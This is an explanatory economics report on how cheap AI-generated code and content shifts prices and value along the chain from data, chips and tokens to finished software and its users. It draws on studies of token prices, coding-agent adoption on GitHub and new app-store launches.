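# How cheap AI-generated software and content changes the price of data, computing power and distribution

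## Commoditisation, and the chain from data and chips to finished work

Commoditisation is the process by which buyers come to see rival products as interchangeable, so sellers compete mainly on price. It happened to the personal computer once many firms could build machines that ran the same programs. Since 2022, AI models that produce code, text and pictures on request have made it a real possibility for much of the work people do on screens. Anyone with access to a capable model can get a first draft of a program, book or illustration in minutes, for little money. Somebody still has to turn that draft into a product and find users for it, so cheap drafts hurt some sellers and help others.

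Commodification means putting on sale something that people did not previously buy and sell, which is different from commoditisation. A homeowner who starts letting a spare bedroom to travellers commodifies it. The bedroom is commoditised only if travellers later stop caring which bedroom they get.

### Marginal cost and the first copy

Suppose two shops each sell a file-conversion program for $10, and buyers cannot tell the programs apart. Supplying one more customer costs either shop $1 in payment fees and support, which is its marginal cost. A shop that cuts its price to $9 takes every customer, and earns $8 on all of them instead of $9 on half. The other shop responds by charging $8. The undercutting stops only near $1, because below that every sale loses money. Two sellers are therefore enough to push the price close to marginal cost, an argument the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand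 made in 1883.

Prices seldom fall that far in practice. A shop with limited capacity cannot serve everyone a lower price attracts, and most products differ a little. Habit also matters a lot in software. The programmer Joel Spolsky writes in *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002) that a hard drive from an IBM computer worked at once in a Dell, but a single unfamiliar keyboard shortcut put him off a free web browser that had every feature he wanted. For companies, switching software can cost far more than buying it. The economist Hal Varian, in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, cites a study in which installing a large business system cost eleven times as much as the software.

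The $1 leaves out the cost of writing the converter. Economists call this the first-copy cost, meaning the cost of making a digital product before any copies are sold. Varian treats a large fixed cost and almost no cost per copy as normal for information goods. He notes that chips come close to this pattern, since a factory costs billions of dollars and each additional chip costs only a few dollars.

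Telephone directories on disc fell in price when the first copy became cheaper to produce. In 1986 the telephone company Nynex charged $10,000 for a disc of the New York directory. Rivals then hired workers in China, at $3.50 a day, to type in the listings. Their discs started at about $200, and competition drove the price down towards the cost of making one more disc. Copying a disc had always been cheap, but the expense of assembling the listings a second time had protected Nynex.

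AI has a similar effect on software by making programs cheaper to write. Copying a program already cost next to nothing, but the cost of writing one kept rivals out. Say an imitator of the $10 converter expects to clear $20,000, before development costs, by the time the price war wipes out the margin. The imitator would stay away if writing the program cost $100,000, but would have reason to try if it cost $5,000.

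More entry need not leave a market with many small sellers in the long run. Desktop publishing let anyone with a $1,000 computer produce reasonably professional pages, and Varian describes an explosion of new magazines, many of which larger publishers later bought. In a theoretical model in *Information Goods vs. Industrial Goods*, the leading firm ends up behaving almost like a monopolist when digital products differ in quality, even though anyone may enter. One explanation is that the maker of the best version pays almost nothing per copy, so it can profitably sell to buyers who, in a market for cars, would settle for a cheaper model. A low cost of making the first copy therefore commoditises a product only where competing versions are about equally good.

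AI can also raise marginal cost. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, distinguishes creating a program from running it, because if a program calls an AI model every time someone uses it, each use adds a computing cost for inference, which means running a trained model to produce output.

| | Runs as ordinary code | Calls an AI model as it runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Written mainly by people** | Mostly fixed development cost; further copies nearly free | Mostly fixed development cost; every use adds inference cost |
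| **Written largely by AI** | Development cost varies with the inference it takes; further copies nearly free | Inference cost in development and again in every use |

A price war can push the price of an AI-written file converter almost to zero, but a service that uses an AI model to answer customers' questions has a price floor set by the cost of running the model.

### From data and chips to a user

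Economists describe production as a stream. Suppliers of an input are upstream of the firms that buy it, and those buyers, being closer to the final customer, are downstream. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses this vocabulary to lay out how an AI system comes about, from mined minerals up to the model in use. Extended downstream to the finished product, the chain has five links:

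1. Data and computing power make a trained model.
2. The model, running on more computing power, produces tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and it is the usual unit in which companies price a model's use.
3. Tokens add up to a draft, such as a working program or a chapter.
4. People turn the draft into a product by choosing, testing and correcting, and by answering for the result.
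5. The product reaches users, through an app store, a search engine, a shop or a sales team.

"Model inputs" here means data and computing power. Akimitsu also counts algorithms. Models produce tokens, which are in turn an input to software and content, so a fall in the price of tokens helps software companies but may hurt the firms that sell them. Models need computing power for training and again every time they run. That computing power depends on chips, the electricity that runs them and the minerals that both require.

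Producing a draft also uses many more tokens than the draft contains. Schieferdecker cites a study of a team of AI agents developing software, in which repeated code review used 59.4% of all tokens. Input to the models, rather than their output, made up 53.9% of the total.

The number of competitors varies greatly along the chain. Akimitsu measures concentration with the standard Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of each seller's percentage share of a market. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same score. That number is nearly nine for the use of AI models in July 2026, about seven for cloud computing, and only a little over one for the advanced packaging that joins the parts of an AI chip. The figure for models is a rough guide because it comes from a single platform, OpenRouter, which routes requests to many providers.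 Having few sellers makes it more plausible that they can raise prices, but does not prove it.

### Three generations of coding tools

The link from tokens to a draft has changed fastest in programming, and programmers keep unusually good records of what they make. They write lines of code in files and bundle related changes into a commit. They then propose one or more commits for the shared version of the program in a pull request, which colleagues review. Pull requests build up a project, and from time to time the developers package the project as a release that others can install. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, sort AI coding tools into three generations, which differ in how far through these stages they reach.

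AI coding tools began with autocomplete. GitHub, the site where many programmers store and share their code, launched its Copilot assistant in June 2022. Copilot suggested the next lines as the developer typed. The developer remained the author and accepted or ignored each suggestion, so the tool sped up writing individual lines of code but not the rest of the work. Chatbots followed within months, but developers mostly had to copy code out of them by hand.

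Coding agents that work beside the developer arrived in early 2025. A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and revises code over many steps. With a tool such as Cursor or Claude Code, the developer describes a task, and the agent edits several files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. The developer watches and approves the changes.

The third generation consists of agents that work on an assigned task while the developer does something else. GitHub introduced one on May 19, 2025. A developer assigns it an issue, a written description of a fault or a wanted feature, as they would to a colleague. The agent works on a rented machine in the cloud and opens a draft pull request when it has finished. Demirer and colleagues point out that the boundary between the second and third generations has blurred, since Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way, and in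 practice the generations differ in the size of the task and how closely the developer supervises it.

Cursor's users moved quickly from autocomplete to agents. In March 2025, Cursor had two and a half times as many autocomplete users as agent users. About a year later, it had twice as many agent users as autocomplete users (InfoQ, 2026). Autonomous cloud agents wrote 35% of the pull requests that Cursor's own engineers merged. These figures come from one company, which sells agents, but GitHub has moved the same way. By September 2026, its tutorials for beginners covered running several agents at once (Cinnamon, 2026, *GitHub Copilot app for Beginners*).

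People are still involved in the process. In *Meet the new Cursor*, Cursor's founders, Truell and Asif, concede that engineers are still "micromanaging individual agents". In *Copilot Agent Mode vs. Cloud Agent*, Bertram (2026) advises teams to check that their reviewers can handle one more pull request before giving an agent a whole backlog. This advice concerns review, while the step that became cheap is writing code, and the gains from all three generations shrink on the way from code to release.

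### Complements, substitutes and two elasticities

Two goods are substitutes if a lower price for one reduces demand for the other. If the price of beef falls from $10 to $8 a kilo, a butcher who sold 100 kilos of chicken a week may sell only 90. Two goods are complements if a lower price for one increases demand for the other. If the fare to Miami drops from $300 to $200, hotels there may fill 1,100 rooms a night instead of 1,000, and can then raise their rates.

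Joel on Software draws a business strategy from this: "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." Microsoft supplied the operating system for IBM's personal computer but took care not to sell IBM an exclusive licence. Dozens of other manufacturers could then build compatible machines and license the same system. Computers became cheap and more people bought them, which increased demand for Microsoft's operating system.

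How strongly a price change affects the rest of the chain depends on two numbers. One is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If a 10% price cut raises sales by 20%, the elasticity is 2 and buyers spend about 8% more in total. If the same cut raises sales by only 5%, the elasticity is 0.5 and total spending falls.

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily producers replace one input with another when relative prices change. If computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour, firms use about 20% more computing for each hour of labour when the elasticity is 2, but only about 2.5% more when it is 0.25. When the elasticity is near zero, firms use the two inputs in almost fixed proportions.

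Demirer and colleagues estimate this elasticity between the output of one rung of the software ladder and the human effort needed on the next at 0.25, which is low. Their model shows the effect at a stage where a one percent increase in either code or human effort raises output by half a percent. If the amount of code increases tenfold and human effort stays the same, output rises by about 26% at an elasticity of 0.25, and a hundredfold increase in code would hardly improve on that. At an elasticity of 2, the tenfold increase would more than quadruple output. The calculation probably understates the gain, because real developers would shift some of the hours saved on coding into reviewing.

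A scarce complement can also command a higher price. Varian retells an example from the economist Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 imagined one firm that owned all the copper and another that owned all the zinc, both selling to makers of brass. Suppose each unit of brass takes one unit of each metal, mining costs nothing, and brass makers buy 12 − P units of each metal when the pair costs P dollars. Each firm sets its most profitable price given the other's, and both charge $4. Brass makers pay $8 for the pair and buy 4 units of each, so each mining firm takes in $16.

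If new sellers then enter the zinc market and drive its price down to zero, the copper firm's best price rises from $4 to $6, and it sells 6 units for $36. Brass makers gain too, because the two metals together now cost them $6 instead of $8. In Varian's account, a firm always profits when the price of its complement falls, but may or may not profit from cutting its own price.

The copper firm could charge more because brass makers could not make brass without copper and nobody else sold it. If many firms had sold copper, its price would have stayed at cost and brass makers would have kept the whole gain. If zinc could have replaced copper, free zinc would have ruined the copper firm.

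As AI makes drafts cheap, the other things needed to produce finished work may become more valuable. Schieferdecker expects that reliable data, computing power and energy may become relatively scarcer as code becomes abundant, along with skill in checking software and the judgement to decide what is worth building. Access to users could also become scarcer. These inputs differ in how many sellers they have, and AI may learn to replace some of them, so it is unclear which sellers will be able to charge more.

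## How a given level of AI capability gets cheaper after a release

The price of AI can mean three things. The first is the price of a fixed level of capability, such as answers as good as those from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The second is the list price of the newest model, which its maker charges per million tokens. The third is a customer's total bill, which also depends on how many tokens the customer uses. Since 2023, the price of a fixed level of capability has fallen very fast, list prices for top new models have barely changed, and many customers' bills have gone up.

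### Capability, list price and the price buyers pay

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) groups several hundred models on OpenRouter by their benchmark scores and tracks the price of the cheapest model in each group. In GPT-4's group, that price fell to about a thousandth of its initial level within two years. *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) reports only about a fortyfold fall at GPT-4's level, from $60 per million output tokens in early 2023 to under $1.50 in early 2025. The estimates differ partly because the first paper tracks the price of input tokens and counts the cheapest model that reaches a score even if hardly anyone uses it.

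The research group Epoch AI reported that the price of a given level of AI performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, at very different speeds for different tasks (*Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, 2025).

Prices kept falling after that. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) reconstructed weekly sales and prices on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026 and used them to calculate three price indexes.

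| What the index follows | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Price after adjusting for capability, speed and other features | −71% |
| Average price buyers paid per token | −17% |
| List prices of models already on sale, weighted by use | about +11% |

At a price decline of 71% a year, a given level of capability costs about a twelfth as much after two years. The average price paid fell far more slowly because buyers used most of the gain to get better models rather than lower prices. Suppose a team paid $3 per million tokens for decent code. A year later, it could get code of the same quality for about 87 cents. If it upgraded as the average buyer did, it paid about $2.50 for better code.

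Makers of closed models, whose trained parameters are kept private, usually don't change a model's price after launch and charge about the same for its successor. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly identical prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, while flagship prices show almost no trend. Flagships now include reasoning models, which use extra tokens to work through a problem before answering and have prices that average 31.5 times those of other models.

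Prices per token also leave out how many tokens a job takes. The Aider coding benchmark accounts for this by recording the cost of a whole run through a fixed set of programming tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that the cheapest run that solved at least 60% of the tasks cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025. That is a 39-fold fall in eight months, whereas a decline of 71% a year would have cut the cost by a little over half. The series probably starts when only expensive models could reach 60%, so it would capture the steepest part of the fall. It also excludes the cost of checking, deploying and maintaining a real program.

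### What pushes the price down

Better chips and better software both make AI cheaper to run, and the gains multiply. If new chips do twice as much computing per dollar and new software needs half as much computing per token, a token costs a quarter as much to produce. Much of the software gain comes from model design. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the model's many parts, so it takes less computing. Providers also store text that a model has already processed, such as a customer's standing instructions, and charge much less when the customer sends it again.

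Epoch AI's *Data Insights* recently estimated the combined effect. In the year to late 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

A released model also makes imitation cheaper. In distillation, developers train a small model to reproduce the output of a larger one. The small model costs less to run, and its developers avoid some of the expense of building the original, much as Nynex's rivals did when they had the telephone listings retyped. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues find distilled models in use but do not estimate how much of the price fall they explain.

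Competition among sellers of open-weight models most resembles the price war between the two shops with identical file converters, because anyone with enough chips can download the weights and sell access. The number of firms selling inference on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mostly because new hosts for open-weight models joined, and 14 of these models had at least ten hosts each. Weighted by use, prices for open-weight models changed in 10.5% of weeks, compared with 0.9% for closed models.

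Du argues that in May 2024 competition replaced technical progress as the main cause of falling prices. The statistical test shows that the trend changed around that month, but it cannot identify the cause. Market concentration did fall over the three years Du studies, from the equivalent of about two equal-sized sellers to about five.

Makers of closed models compete mainly by releasing new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025, and Anthropic never changed the model's price. Anthropic released a successor in late February, and within four weeks the older model had lost three quarters of that share. Zhang and colleagues estimate, however, that newer models from rival firms take about four fifths of the share that a frontier model loses in its first year, while price cuts on older models account for almost none of the loss.

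Some of the fall in prices may be temporary. Xing argues that providers with spare capacity have been selling tokens below cost to win customers, and expects prices to rise once demand outgrows the supply of chips, electricity and data centres. The data to October 2026 show no general rise, although two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, became more expensive when their makers ended promotional launch prices.

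### How far open-weight models trail

A lab can charge a large premium for a capability only until somebody publishes a model that matches it. In October 2026, the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card lagged the frontier by a year or less on several general tests. Larger open-weight models were probably closer. The gap in cyber capabilities may also differ from the gap in programming or writing, so six months to a year is only a rough range.

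Even six months is a long time in this market. The median frontier model loses half of its share of OpenRouter's revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period, and three quarters within 20 weeks. By the time an open-weight model catches up, the buyers who most want capability have usually moved to a better model, so it competes mainly for customers who are satisfied with older quality. Switching is faster on OpenRouter than in the wider market, since its customers are mostly app developers who can change models by editing one line of code. Large companies that have tested a model carefully probably switch more slowly.

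### Why bills rise anyway

Suppose a developer spends a day asking a chatbot for code and uses 100,000 tokens at $10 per million, which costs $1. Later the price drops to $1 per million, and the developer gives the same kind of work to an agent that uses 2 million tokens. Each token now costs a tenth as much, but the developer uses 20 times as many, so the bill doubles to $2.

Agents use so many tokens because they work in steps and, at each step, resend much of the record so far to the model. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest buyers of programming tokens on OpenRouter are coding agents that process trillions of tokens a week.

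Companies are also budgeting more for AI. Firms told the Atlanta Fed (2026) that they spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. Those averages cover workers of every kind, and employers probably spend far more on AI for developers who run agents for hours a day.

OpenAI's researchers are very heavy users of coding agents. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that their usage, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that pace it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the pace cannot last long. OpenAI also does not pay its own list prices. Still, the finding suggests that skilled people can find uses for far more tokens than most employers now buy.

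What a customer pays also depends on its contract. Many companies pay a fixed fee per user, which hides the cost of heavy use. In Oman Observer's *What are companies getting for all that AI spending?*, a representative of Elisity estimates that the company's AI spending would quadruple if it paid by the token, as organisations with more than a few hundred users normally do. Elisity would then have to reconsider how it uses AI.

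Customers can lower their bills by sending easy work to cheaper models. On the cloud platform Vercel, customers used nearly twice as many OpenAI tokens in July 2026 as in June, but the total value of those tokens at list prices rose by only about 15%, so the average token cost roughly 40% less (Peterson, 2026, *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*). The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) also found that an index of the price and mix of tokens customers buy was falling in June, and suggested that customers were shifting to cheaper models.

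### How token demand responds to price

If the lower price alone had caused the twentyfold rise in the developer's use, the price elasticity of demand would be about 1.3. But the developer also switched from a chatbot to a more capable agent, and might have used many more tokens even at the old price. Economists therefore look for price changes without a change in quality.

Many hosts sell the same open-weight model at different prices, and Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues use these differences to estimate how demand responds to price. They have 32,539 daily observations of how many tokens a host sold of a particular model. Comparing hosts of the same model gives a price elasticity of 1.08, or 1.11 after also allowing for lasting differences between hosts and daily swings in each model's popularity. A simple comparison across all models gives 0.55, which is misleading because better models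 tend to cost more and also attract more use.

With a price elasticity of 1.11, a host that cuts its price earns slightly more revenue, but it takes much of the extra business from other hosts. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, which makes customers look more sensitive to price than they are. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues conclude that the whole market's elasticity is well below a single host's, and that a general price cut would probably reduce total spending in the short run. Demand could respond more over several years, since firms need time to find uses for cheap tokens.

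Zhang and colleagues estimate a price elasticity of about 0.7 by comparing different models, after allowing for capability, speed and developer. They tried two methods of isolating price changes unrelated to quality, but neither worked. If more expensive models have advantages that benchmarks miss, the true elasticity is higher. A seller facing an elasticity of 0.7 could also raise its price by 10%, lose about 7% of its sales, and end up with more revenue and fewer tokens to serve. A profit-maximising lab would therefore keep raising prices until customers became more sensitive to them. Either the estimate is too low, or labs are holding prices down to win market share.

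With a constant price elasticity of 0.7, a tenfold price cut would raise use about fivefold and halve total spending. With an elasticity of 1.11, the same cut would raise use nearly thirteenfold and spending by about 29%. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes both patterns. Demand looks insensitive to price overall because companies will pay a lot for critical tasks, but use of some very cheap and fast models has grown enough to raise total token use.

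Price explains only a small part of the growth. OpenRouter's weekly volume rose almost 14,000-fold, from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, while the average price paid fell by roughly 40%. Demand would have to be implausibly sensitive to price for that drop to account for the increase. OpenRouter was also gaining customers, and the models were becoming able to do work they couldn't do before.

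### Whether models are becoming commodities

Ara Khazarian, chief economist of the business-spending company Ramp, sees a "crack in the AI thesis" in how customers now buy tokens. Fortune (2026) describes the worry that tokens will become as interchangeable as salt or wheat, and adds that owners of commodities are not worth $2 trillion. Xing goes further and proposes a futures market. On this view, buyers care about the quality and speed of an answer and have no reason to care which company's chips produced it.

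Routine work such as translation often goes to cheap models. In late 2025, OpenRouter users paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation, against $1.40 for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results). Most of the platform's use went to models well below the frontier. Zhang and colleagues find that a frontier model's share of translation work does not decline over its first year, despite newer releases, whereas its share of programming work halves in nine weeks.

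Programming makes up half of OpenRouter's classified traffic, and buyers there don't choose mainly on price. Across the platform, other things equal, a model that scores one standard deviation higher on capability has about fifteen times the market share, while a model at half the price has only about 1.6 times the share. The capability figure could include other strengths, such as reliability, but it stays large when Zhang and colleagues compare models from the same developer in the same quarter. Leading models lose customers quickly, mainly to better models.

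Open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, yet they handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. Buyers therefore don't seem to treat the two as interchangeable. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks miss differences in quality, or that buyers distrust open-weight models because of privacy concerns, weaker brands or poorer support. Even hosts of the same open-weight model charge widely different prices, partly because some run it faster.

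Large companies seem less ready to switch models than app developers. In mid-2025, slightly more than half of firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud service used only one model in a given month, and most of the others sent more than 90% of their work to one model. This gives an established supplier some protection against losing customers, although those firms could choose only from the models that Azure offered.

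### What the leading labs earn and spend

Anthropic reported $17 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter, or a little under 60 cents per dollar of sales. Staff, distributors and other costs used up the remaining $7 billion, and Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million in its securities filing. These figures can't be used to calculate the margin on a token, because a lab's computing budget covers research and training as well as work for customers.

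The company's position has nevertheless improved a great deal. In 2025 its operating losses exceeded $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to reports that Peterson cites. Revenue growth alone does not prove pricing power, because a firm selling a commodity could also multiply its revenue if demand grew fast enough. Better evidence of pricing power is that closed models keep their launch prices while open-weight models with similar scores sell for a fraction of the price.

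Labs do not keep all of that premium. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces, where distribution fees took about 16% of sales. The cloud companies collect those fees, sell Anthropic computing power, and in some cases develop rival models. Anthropic has also signed long contracts for computing capacity, and must pay about 80% of the obligations Peterson describes even if customers do not use the capacity. Many of its large customers reportedly have no long-term contracts with it.

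A lab also has little time to recover the cost of each model. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and the lab keeps 60% of its revenue after running costs. On Zhang and colleagues' figures, its sales would need to be running at $2.6 billion to $3.1 billion a year four weeks after release to repay the development cost. The lab benefits for longer from what it learns, because it can use the same data and methods in its next model. When a release puts a developer ahead of the other leading labs, its lead in capability shrinks by about 40% to 50% a year, whereas a single model loses 96% of its revenue share. Labs that can keep paying for new models therefore hold most of the pricing power, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year.

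Investors are betting that the leaders can keep this up. Peterson calculates that Anthropic would need annual revenue between $386 billion and $1.47 trillion in ten years to justify its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Its sales in the third quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of $68 billion. The lower target assumes that investors accept a 10% annual return and that Anthropic eventually keeps 40% of its revenue as cash after paying for computing, research and new models. Anthropic could hardly keep that much if customers came to see its tokens as interchangeable with those of an open-weight model.

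## From generated code to software that people use

Cheaper tokens make code cheaper to write, but code reaches users only as finished programs. Demirer and colleagues provide the fullest evidence on how much of the gain reaches users. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers who took up AI coding tools in 2022 or 2025. Together, the three generations of tools raised the number of lines of code an average developer changed to about 17 times the earlier level, but raised the number of releases to only 1.3 times.

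### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records with confidential Microsoft data on Copilot to find out who used which tool. Other tools leave public traces. For example, Claude Code loads its instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so the date a developer first edited such a file shows roughly when they started using the tool.

The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who never visibly used any of the tools. That developer had submitted a pull request at the same time of year, one year earlier, and had made a similar number of commits in the preceding eleven weeks. The researchers went back a year because many developers in 2025 probably used AI without leaving a public trace, and comparing adopters with them would have hidden part of the effect. The estimates below are for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting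 had passed.

| Stage | What it counts each week | Autocomplete | Agents beside the developer | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Lines added, changed or deleted | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files | Different files edited | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | Saved bundles of related changes | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
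| Pull requests | Proposals to add changes to the shared version | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Repositories | Separate projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | Projects that published a new version | +10% | +20% | no estimate | 1.3 times |

The last column is the sum of the separate effects. For commits, increases of 36%, 109% and 34% add up to about 180%, which brings the total to 2.8 times the original number. These sums combine different groups of developers, because the autocomplete estimate comes from people who subscribed in 2022 and the agent estimates come from people who adopted in 2025. The gains mostly get smaller at stages closer to a release, although autonomous agents add more to pull requests than to commits because they open pull requests themselves.

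Releases are the hardest stage to measure. Demirer and colleagues count how many of the projects a developer has recently worked on publish a new version in a given week. They have to leave out anyone whose projects had no release in the weeks before adoption, which leaves only about one in six Claude Code adopters. The figure of 1.3 therefore excludes people who release a program for the first time thanks to AI. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code adopters but hardly at all among users of Codex or of Copilot's interactive agent, perhaps because Claude Code attracted more skilled developers.

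### How far to trust the estimates

The averages give every developer equal weight, however little they used to write. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits.

Demirer and colleagues report that the effects of agents that work beside the developer varied widely with how active developers were before adoption. The most active tenth made 12% more commits and 9% more pull requests, but their releases and lines of code hardly changed. In the least active tenth, lines of code rose more than a hundredfold from a very low base. The 17-fold increase is therefore an average of individual changes, and the total code these developers wrote grew much less.

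Another worry is that people may take up a new tool just as they start a busy period. To check, the researchers repeated the analysis for two products without AI. People who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid plan with extra features for working together, made 14% more commits in the long run, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. People who started using Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, made 23% more.

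Docker may itself make developers more productive, so Demirer and colleagues treat its effect as the most that busy periods could explain. After they subtract it, an 86% increase in commits remains for coding agents. The evidence that agents lead to more releases is weaker. Releases rose by 20% for users of agents that work alongside the developer and by 12% for Docker users, a difference within the margin of error.

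Model upgrades provide better evidence that AI caused much of the increase. Among developers who adopted Claude Code soon after its launch, the gain in commits rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Any initial burst of enthusiasm would have faded by then. The autocomplete result is also fairly close to the gain of about 26% found in earlier field experiments.

The study covers only public projects. Microsoft's records suggest that public traces identify about a quarter of the people who use GitHub's autonomous agent, so the study misses most software that companies write for themselves or sell. It also doesn't directly measure quality, and its data stop in early 2026, before the release of today's strongest models.

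### The weak-link model

A weak link is a production step that limits total output however productive the other steps become. If a team can review ten pull requests a day, an agent that writes fifty will mostly lengthen the queue. Demirer and colleagues describe this with a CES production function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. Each stage combines the output of the stage before it with new effort. If that effort stays fixed while incoming work grows by a factor A, the stage's output grows by a factor G:

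G = [w × A^ρ + (1 − w)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between incoming work and effort. At the start, 1% more incoming work raises output by w percent, where w is the weight on incoming work.

Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. This is why output in the earlier example, where code and human effort have equal weights of 0.5, can never rise by more than 26%. As the amount of code grows, A^−3 shrinks towards zero, which leaves only the 0.5 for human effort in the brackets, and 0.5 to the power of minus one third is 1.26. Output could at most double with an elasticity of 0.5, and grow eightfold with one of 0.75. There is no limit if the elasticity is 1 or above.

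The researchers estimated the elasticity from the autocomplete results alone, because autocomplete helps only with writing code. A weight of 0.75 and an elasticity of 0.25 best reproduced the decline from 228% more lines to 10% more releases. With that higher weight, unlimited code could raise the next stage's output by 59%. But the gain shrinks at each later stage, and after five steps releases would rise by only about 9%.

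Agents that work beside the developer raised releases by 20%, more than unlimited code could under these assumptions. If the model is right, agents must also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. Help at a later stage raises releases more because fewer bottlenecks follow. In the fitted model, doubling the amount of code raises releases by about 8%, compared with about 25% for doubling the number of pull requests.

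The elasticity estimate of 0.25 is fragile. Demirer and colleagues call their production function highly stylised, and the estimate depends heavily on the steep drop from the increase in lines of code to the increase in files. Docker users show a similar pattern, with 183% more lines, 68% more files and 12% more releases. Part of the drop may therefore come from erratic line counts, in which case the true elasticity would be higher.

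The limit is also higher if developers use the time they save for later stages. Suppose coding used to take half of a developer's time and now takes none. The developer can then do twice as much of the other work, so the limit in the equal-weights example rises from 1.26 times the original output to about 2.5 times. The gain would be smaller for most teams. An analysis by the consultancy Bain, cited in *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, found that writing and testing code makes up only about 25% to 35% of the work on a software project.

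In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Kwa (2026) allows for this shift and argues for a higher elasticity, of 0.5 or more. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding and other research work were very poor substitutes, people would have moved nearly all their time out of coding. At an elasticity of 0.3, they would spend only 3.5% of their time on it and would need to write code about 114 times as fast to produce the eightfold increase, which Kwa finds implausible.

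Kwa's calculation implies that AI has made these researchers about 2.5 times as productive, with a range of two to three. Kwa assumes that they divide their time sensibly and that the extra code is nearly as useful as the old, but acknowledges that AI may write longer code for the same function and that people now build things they would never have bothered to write by hand. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion. The two elasticities measure different things, since Kwa compares coding with all other research work, while Demirer and colleagues compare the output of one stage with effort at the next.

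### More apps, but little sign of more use

A release on GitHub may never reach anyone outside the project, so Demirer and colleagues also counted new products in four marketplaces: Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store for browser extensions, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

| Marketplace | New products per month | Products with almost no early audience |
|---|---|---|
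| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 from 2023 to early 2025; about 100,000 in April 2026 | Share with fewer than 10 ratings rose from 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | Fell to about 42,000 by January 2025; recovered to about 60,000 in 2026 | Share with 100 downloads or fewer rose slightly |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 in 2023; about 13,000 in 2026 | Share with fewer than 10 downloads rose from 18% to 31% |
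| SourceForge | No acceleration | Not compared |

AI probably explains only part of these increases. Apple's numbers rose sharply as coding agents spread in 2025, but growth in Chrome extensions started in 2024. Extensions are simpler to write than apps, so autocomplete and chatbots may already have helped by then. Google Play removes a lot of apps, which makes its figures harder to interpret.

Demirer and colleagues added up the use that each month's new products in the three larger stores attracted in their first three months. They measured this by downloads for Google Play and Chrome, and by the number of ratings for Apple, which does not publish downloads. Between 2024 and 2025, total early use stayed roughly flat for new Apple and Google apps and continued to fall for new Chrome extensions. The additional products therefore brought no visible increase in total use.

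The new apps might still have suited some users better. Someone who switches from a general budgeting app to one designed for freelancers may be happier without using more software. Demirer and colleagues reject this possibility because a growing share of new apps found almost no audience. That evidence doesn't rule it out, because the number of apps with an audience can rise while their share falls. If Apple's monthly launches doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would still rise by a third.

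Low quality and slow discovery are two plausible reasons why use has not kept up. Cheap code lets people publish apps that they would once have abandoned, and an app that works may still need months of testing and improvement before anyone wants it. Good apps may also go unnoticed when twice as many compete for attention, because people have limited time to try new ones and store rankings and recommendations can feature only so many.

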